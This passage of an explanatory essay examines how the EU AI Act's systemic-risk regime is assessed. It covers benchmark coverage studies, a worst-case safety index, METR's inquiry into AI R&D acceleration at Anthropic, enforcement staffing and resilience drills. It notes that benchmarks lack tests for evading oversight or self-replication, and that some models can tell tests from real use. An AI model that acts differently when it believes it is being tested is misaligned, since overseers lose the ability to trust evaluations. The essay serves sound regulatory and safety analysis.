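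Other risks can still be included through a second, more open procedure. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to list other risks that could be systemic, based on broad types of risk in an appendix, and then decide which ones are. When in doubt, developers should return to the Act's definition, which covers serious effects on "society as a whole". Mass unemployment seems to qualify, but the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. If law firms could replace their legal secretaries with a cheap model two years behind the best, a developer could argue that the lost jobs have nothing to do with its newest model.

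Market concentration fits even less well, because no developer can observe it alone. A company knows how many hospitals use its model, but not how many of those hospitals have a working alternative. However, under the Code, developers should consider current adoption rates when they identify risks, so data about use has some place in the procedure.

The Act deals with AI in hiring and credit scoring separately, under its rules for high-risk systems. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that an amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. From then on, some organisations must assess how these systems affect fundamental rights before using them. Such an assessment could reveal that an employer's software treats applicants unfairly. It would be less likely to reveal a correlated failure, since each of 156 employers could submit an acceptable assessment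 while all of them rejected the same people.

### Matching public questions to the Code

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how much of the Code's subject matter the well-known benchmarks cover. The Code lists sources of risk, including what a model can do and how it tends to behave. The researchers turned these into 13 capabilities, such as evading human oversight, and nine tendencies, such as discriminatory bias. They then read five large developers' documents to see which benchmarks the companies used, chose five of the benchmarks and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Together the six contain 194,955 questions.

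A language model matched each question to the list. To check the matches, human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, including at least 30 from each benchmark. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, which are all central to loss of control.

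The first two figures need careful interpretation. One of the six benchmarks, BBQ, consists of 58,492 questions about social bias. If the language model had classified all of these only as bias, that category would account for a sixth of the average, and the two leading categories could not add up to 92.8%. Either a question could count under several categories, or the model classified many of the bias questions as something else.

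The zeros are more reliable, but they cover six benchmarks made up mostly of exam-style questions. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, which are somewhat relevant to cyber offence and automated AI research. They also left out SecureBio, although their survey found it in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. Multiple-choice questions are unlikely to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The result is good evidence that a developer can't satisfy the Code with the scores it usually advertises, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for these dangers.

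### Capability, safety and reach

The Commission's Joint Research Centre asked outside experts how the EU should classify models and published six of their studies. The studies give the experts' views, not the Commission's. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), one of the six, starts from the observation that a very capable model is not necessarily dangerous and a less capable one may be. For example, two models with the same chemistry score may respond quite differently to a request for help with a nerve agent.

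Vanschoren therefore proposes two triggers. Capability tests would show what a model can do, and safety benchmarks would show how readily it does harmful things when asked. To save money, a regulator would require the more expensive safety tests only for models above some level of capability or intended for high-risk fields.

This saving weakens the argument for two triggers. A model just below the threshold that nobody intends for a sensitive use would avoid the expensive tests, even if it helped anyone who asked about explosives. Giving every model a short, cheap safety test would reduce the problem, and one survey that Vanschoren cites lists 144 safety evaluations to choose from. Many are narrow, though, and many contain questions that a language model wrote, which can be unreliable. Tests for cyber offence are fairly mature, while those for harmful manipulation were at an early stage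 when the study appeared.

The third part of the full recommendation is reach, which is covered in a separate study in the collection, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as Criterion for Systemic Risk*. Reach is hard to measure. Suppose one model has a million registered users who each ask it one question a month, and another has 50,000 who each run 1,000 automated tasks a month. The first model has 20 times as many users, but the second handles 50 times as many requests. For an open-weight model, which people download and run on their own machines, the developer may know neither number. A regulator interested in widespread use would do better to ask for the number of tasks, broken down by sector, though only some developers could supply it.

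### The worst of several answers

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built something close to the safety half of this proposal in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*. Their Systemic Risk Index, published in September, sorts 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four named risks. It therefore covers systemic risk as the EU uses the term and has no category for jobs or market concentration, but it does show that public tests for loss of control now exist.

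The index doesn't count a model's answer to the original item, because the model may have seen it in training. The researchers make four variations that ask for the same thing, for example in different wording or a different tone. They also place the request in an invented working situation with documents, earlier messages and some pressure to finish the job. Each item has several scores, and users of the website can choose to see the average or only the lowest.

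Across 18 models, scores were 14 to 37 points lower when the worst case replaced the average. Repeated sampling alone explains part of this drop. If a model gives a safe answer 90% of the time, and its five answers to an item vary independently, all five will be safe only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The score would fall by 31 points even if the model had no particular weakness to any type of request. The worst-case score is still the better measure of what a determined attacker could obtain, since an attacker can also ask five times. The average better predicts what ordinary users will encounter.

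One human rater, who did not know how the researchers had made each variation, judged that 83% of the sampled variations kept the original harm. The rest may have tested something else. Agreement was lowest for harmful manipulation, so scores in that category are the least certain. Seven of the nine developers got their lowest scores in that category.

Users can also decide how much a model's capability should count against it. With s for the safety score, c for capability and w for the weight on capability, the index calculates

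score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Two invented models show how much depends on w.

| | Safety | Capability | Score with w = 0 | Score with w = 0.5 | Score with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, capable model | 80 | 60 | 80 | 57 | 40 |
| Careless, weak model | 50 | 20 | 50 | 63 | 80 |

Either order is defensible, because the capable model is less likely to help an attacker but would be more useful if it did. The law gives no value for w, and Emmerson and colleagues sensibly leave the choice of value visible instead of settling it themselves. Readers may still read too much into the grades. In a survey of 21 people who tried the website, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

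### What only developers can report

Developers' reports also give less attention to economic and social effects. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compared 186 reports that developers published alongside their models with 183 post-release evaluations. The developers wrote little about social impact, and what they wrote was often superficial. Over time, they wrote less about bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and performance differences between groups more widely and more rigorously.

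Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows where its data came from, what training cost and who filtered disturbing material. In interviews, developers said such disclosures tend to get low priority unless they help sell the product or a regulator demands them. This is a fairly strong argument for legal duties to report, since competition doesn't lead developers to disclose this information.

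### An inquiry inside a developer

One alternative is to let an outsider look at the internal data. METR has done this with Anthropic several times in 2026, mostly to find out how much AI is speeding up AI research. The speedup matters for the risk of losing control of AI and for how long society has to adapt to each new model.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the models, and METR objected to its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR's own developer trial had shown how badly people can judge their own speed. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the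 company's early-warning threshold.

An outside evaluation can depend heavily on the developer. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days.

The November inquiry was much more extensive. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

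The published part of the evidence is a benchmark index, Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI scale. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The ratio also depends on the spacing of the Epoch AI scale, so "twice as fast" is approximate. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of hard items.

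METR had better evidence than this, but could not publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redacted material. The researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, even with access to all of it.

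Readers therefore have to take more on trust from METR than they would from an ordinary study. METR helps somewhat by describing what is missing and disclosing possible conflicts of interest. It took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to its models, and one team member had declined a job offer from the company. METR also notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. A regulator with a legal right to the documents would have less reason to worry about losing access.

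Some coverage also left out the finding's qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. That may prove right, but METR published no forecast of future models, and it reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

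### Enforcement in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal right, which METR lacks, to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

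The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Developers in the most strictly regulated class received additional questions about their duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. None of the reported questions concerned employment or dependence on a few suppliers.

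These are early steps, and critics within the EU have complained about their pace and resources (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Uuk describes an open letter whose signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. That seems the right priority, because a regulator that can't repeat a developer's tests gains little from the right to see the scores.

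### Benchmarks as early warnings

With 36 people, the EU can't investigate every version of every model in depth. Benchmarks have an advantage here because they are inexpensive and a developer can run the same test on each new version before anybody uses it.

Suppose developers produce 100 model versions in a year, five of them dangerous in a particular way. A thorough study with experts costs €200,000 per version, and a benchmark test costs €1,000. Studying all 100 versions would cost €20 million. If the benchmark flags four of the dangerous versions and ten harmless ones, the regulator can test all 100 and study only those 14, for a total of €2.9 million. The benchmark can be useful for this purpose without measuring how much harm a model would do, as long as it is right often enough about which models need closer study.

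The drawback is that the fifth dangerous version passes. If it passed by chance, a second benchmark will probably catch it, but more tests of the same kind won't help if the danger arises only when people rely on the model for months. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one.

Regulators could also use benchmarks to get early warning of problems from widespread use. They could check which questions the leading models get wrong together, as Kim and colleagues did, as well as how many each model gets wrong. If several models all misread the same kind of court deadline, it would be useful to know before law firms adopt them, and developers' existing test records may already show such shared errors.

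### Watching outcomes and measuring resilience

Assessing effects that come from people and organisations requires monitoring after release. The Code already calls for developers to monitor their own models. Economic effects need wider monitoring, because a firm that stops hiring trainees has no reason to tell its AI supplier. Such monitoring also covers widely used models below the EU's computing threshold.

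Its weakness is delay. Suppose law firms in a country hire an average of 1,000 legal secretaries a month, with a standard deviation of 50. If hiring falls by 100, the fall is twice the standard deviation and is noticeable after one month. A fall of 20 is only noticeable in an average over many months. The uncertainty in an average over n months is 50/√n, so it takes about 25 months before a fall of 20 is twice the uncertainty. Researchers would still have to show that AI caused the fall. More detailed data, such as hiring figures for firms that adopted AI in different months, helps with both problems.

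Bengio and colleagues use "resilience" to mean society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks from AI. It is worth measuring because the measurement doesn't require anyone to predict which model will fail or when. A health ministry could run drills in which it switches off an AI system in a sample of hospitals for a morning, with extra staff standing by, and records how long each hospital takes to return to a safe way of working.

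If 150 of a country's 200 hospitals depend on one supplier's model, and 140 of them can work safely without it within an hour, an outage is mostly a nuisance. If only 50 can, the same outage leaves 100 hospitals still unable to work safely after an hour. The model's benchmark score and the number of hospitals using it are the same in both cases. Repeating the drill each year would also show whether staff were losing the skill to work unaided.

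Drills take time and carry some risk, and they suit sudden failures better than slow ones. For job losses, a closer equivalent would be to measure how many displaced workers find similar pay within a year. Measures of resilience can also mislead if they count back-ups without checking what those back-ups depend on. A hospital may have a contract with a second supplier whose product runs on the same underlying model as the first, so the drill has to switch off the model and not just the first supplier's product.
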